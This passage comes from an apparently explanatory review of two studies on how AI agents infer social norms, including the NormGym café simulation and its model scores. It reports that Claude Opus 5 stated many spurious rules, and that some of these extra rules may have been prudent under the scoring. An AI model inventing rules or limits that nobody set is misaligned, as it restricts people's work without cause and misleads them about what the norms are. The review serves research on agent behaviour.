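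They also give no figures for how often newcomers copied the costly habits, which would be the most direct evidence. They infer that copying continued from the fact that scores fell most for the models and modules that had copied most before. But those models and modules had also followed norms best, so their scores had the furthest to fall. Indiscriminate copying remains a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it.

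### Learning norms in a simulated café

A second group, which shares two members with the first, tested much stronger models. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated café with other agents and gave it errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applied to everyone. The researchers wrote 50 norms of four kinds, covering where agents could go, how they moved, how they queued and how they shared space. One norm required everyone to leave by the left door, another allowed movement only on even-numbered turns, and a third required agents to queue in a zigzag.

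Any agent that broke the norm got a red X that everyone could see for one step. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm and updated a written guess about it along the way. It then used its final guess in new test episodes, some in the café and some in places it had not seen, such as a library. The researchers designed these episodes so that the shortest route always broke the norm. The newcomer succeeded only if it completed both of its goals without breaking the norm.

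| Newcomer | Same café | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

*Share of test episodes completed without breaking the norm, from Li and colleagues. The human figures cover 25 of the 50 norms.*

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 4 percent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only a few points lower in new places, which suggests that what they had learned did not depend on one floor plan.

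The human score of 88.0 percent is not a fair benchmark for the models because Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, so each of the 25 norms got about four attempts. If a typical person had a 40 percent chance of mastering a norm, the chance that at least one of four people would master it would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, or much better. The researchers used the best performances to check that people could solve the tasks, and the score is adequate for that.

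### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves. They improved less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents had acted without penalty. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's guess was that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this guess, all without penalty. Every violation in NormGym brings a red X, so one such move should have been enough to reject the guess. The model revised it only after receiving a penalty itself.

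Most people, by contrast, said they had learned by watching others, or equally from others' experience and their own. An AI agent that has to offend people before it learns their norms would be awkward to work with and, in some workplaces, dangerous.

Part of this weakness may come from how the researchers set up the models' memory. At each step, the model received a text record of the last ten steps, including everyone's positions and any penalties of its own, plus a list of up to five of its older violations. Other agents' penalties appeared only as red crosses in the current image, and disappeared after one step unless the model had mentioned them in its reasoning. The model therefore had a fuller record of its own mistakes than of other agents' mistakes. The memory setup does not fully explain the 173 moves, since a model could have noticed agents from different groups walking past each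 other without penalty in almost any image.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried training it to pick the right norm from a list, to choose permissible actions, to judge other agents' actions, or to do the last two together. The model improved considerably at these exercises, with its accuracy at judging whether an action broke a norm rising from 53 to 80 percent, for example. In the full test, however, its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes), and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. A larger model might benefit more, but the researchers did not test one.

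### Why the two studies differ on copying

Li and colleagues also retested GPT-5.6 Sol in their simulation on eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the background agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. Li and colleagues concluded that simple imitation does not generally explain its success. This seems to contradict the debate experiment, which found indiscriminate copying.

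| | Debate experiment | NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| Model that inferred the norm | Smaller models, such as Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Writing messages | Moving around a room |
| Who had the habit | Individual background agents | All background agents |
| Sanction | No response to the newcomer | Red X on any agent |
| What counted | Copying any habit | Completing the task without breaking the norm |

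*How the two tests of unenforced habits differed.*

Stronger models may be better at telling norms from habits. In NormGym, the leading models did far better than the small ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that edited messages in the debate. But no model took both tests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The sanctions in NormGym are also far more informative than those in the debate. A red X appears immediately and shows which agent's move broke the norm. In the debate, the background agents never broke the norm, so a newcomer could learn about sanctions only from refusals of its own messages. Each refusal was a response to a whole message, which might have lacked several things at once. Infer + Edit and Direct Edit had even less information because they used only the background agents' messages. In those messages, both agents included the lightning bolt while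 only one included the star, but with just two agents this is a subtle clue.

The biggest difference is that Wynn and colleagues counted copying, whereas Li and colleagues counted success. An agent that copied the others' habit of pausing after every move would take longer to cross the room, but it could still reach its goals without breaking a rule about doors. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores on six norms therefore do not show that it ignored the habits. On one of the two norms where its performance fell, it seems to have taken the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

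The choice of norms also affects the result. The researchers selected eight norms on which the model had already scored perfectly, so it probably understood them unusually well. But each norm was tested in only a few episodes, so some of the perfect scores may have been lucky, and performance might have fallen on one or two norms even without the added habit.

The two studies agreed more closely about what the models believed. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model in NormGym, often stated four or more rules when only one norm existed. Overall, 43 percent of the rules it stated were spurious, meaning that the norm did not imply them. In one case, it correctly described how to queue, then added an exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, so the exact percentage depends on another model's judgment, but the extra rules resemble the mistaken descriptions in the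 debate experiment and the false norms that Oldenburg and Tan's learner accepted.

In NormGym, some of these extra rules may have been prudent. Models lost 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step, so a ten-step detour around an area was worthwhile if there was more than a 5 percent chance that entering it broke the norm. However, the models had to state their best guess about the norm, not list everything that might be risky. A person who relied on such a list to learn how the café worked would learn several false rules.

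Neither study shows whether an agent would suspect a norm without a hint. In NormGym, the model was told that a social norm might apply and was asked to infer it. In the debate, the newcomer received no such hint, but three of the four modules did. In both studies, the norms also stayed fixed and the community enforced them consistently. Real communities change their norms, overlook some breaches and punish others late, which would make norms harder to tell from habits.

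Neither group tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the newest models would do. Giving these models both tests, and recording what they copy as well as whether they succeed, would show whether they still mistake habits for norms.
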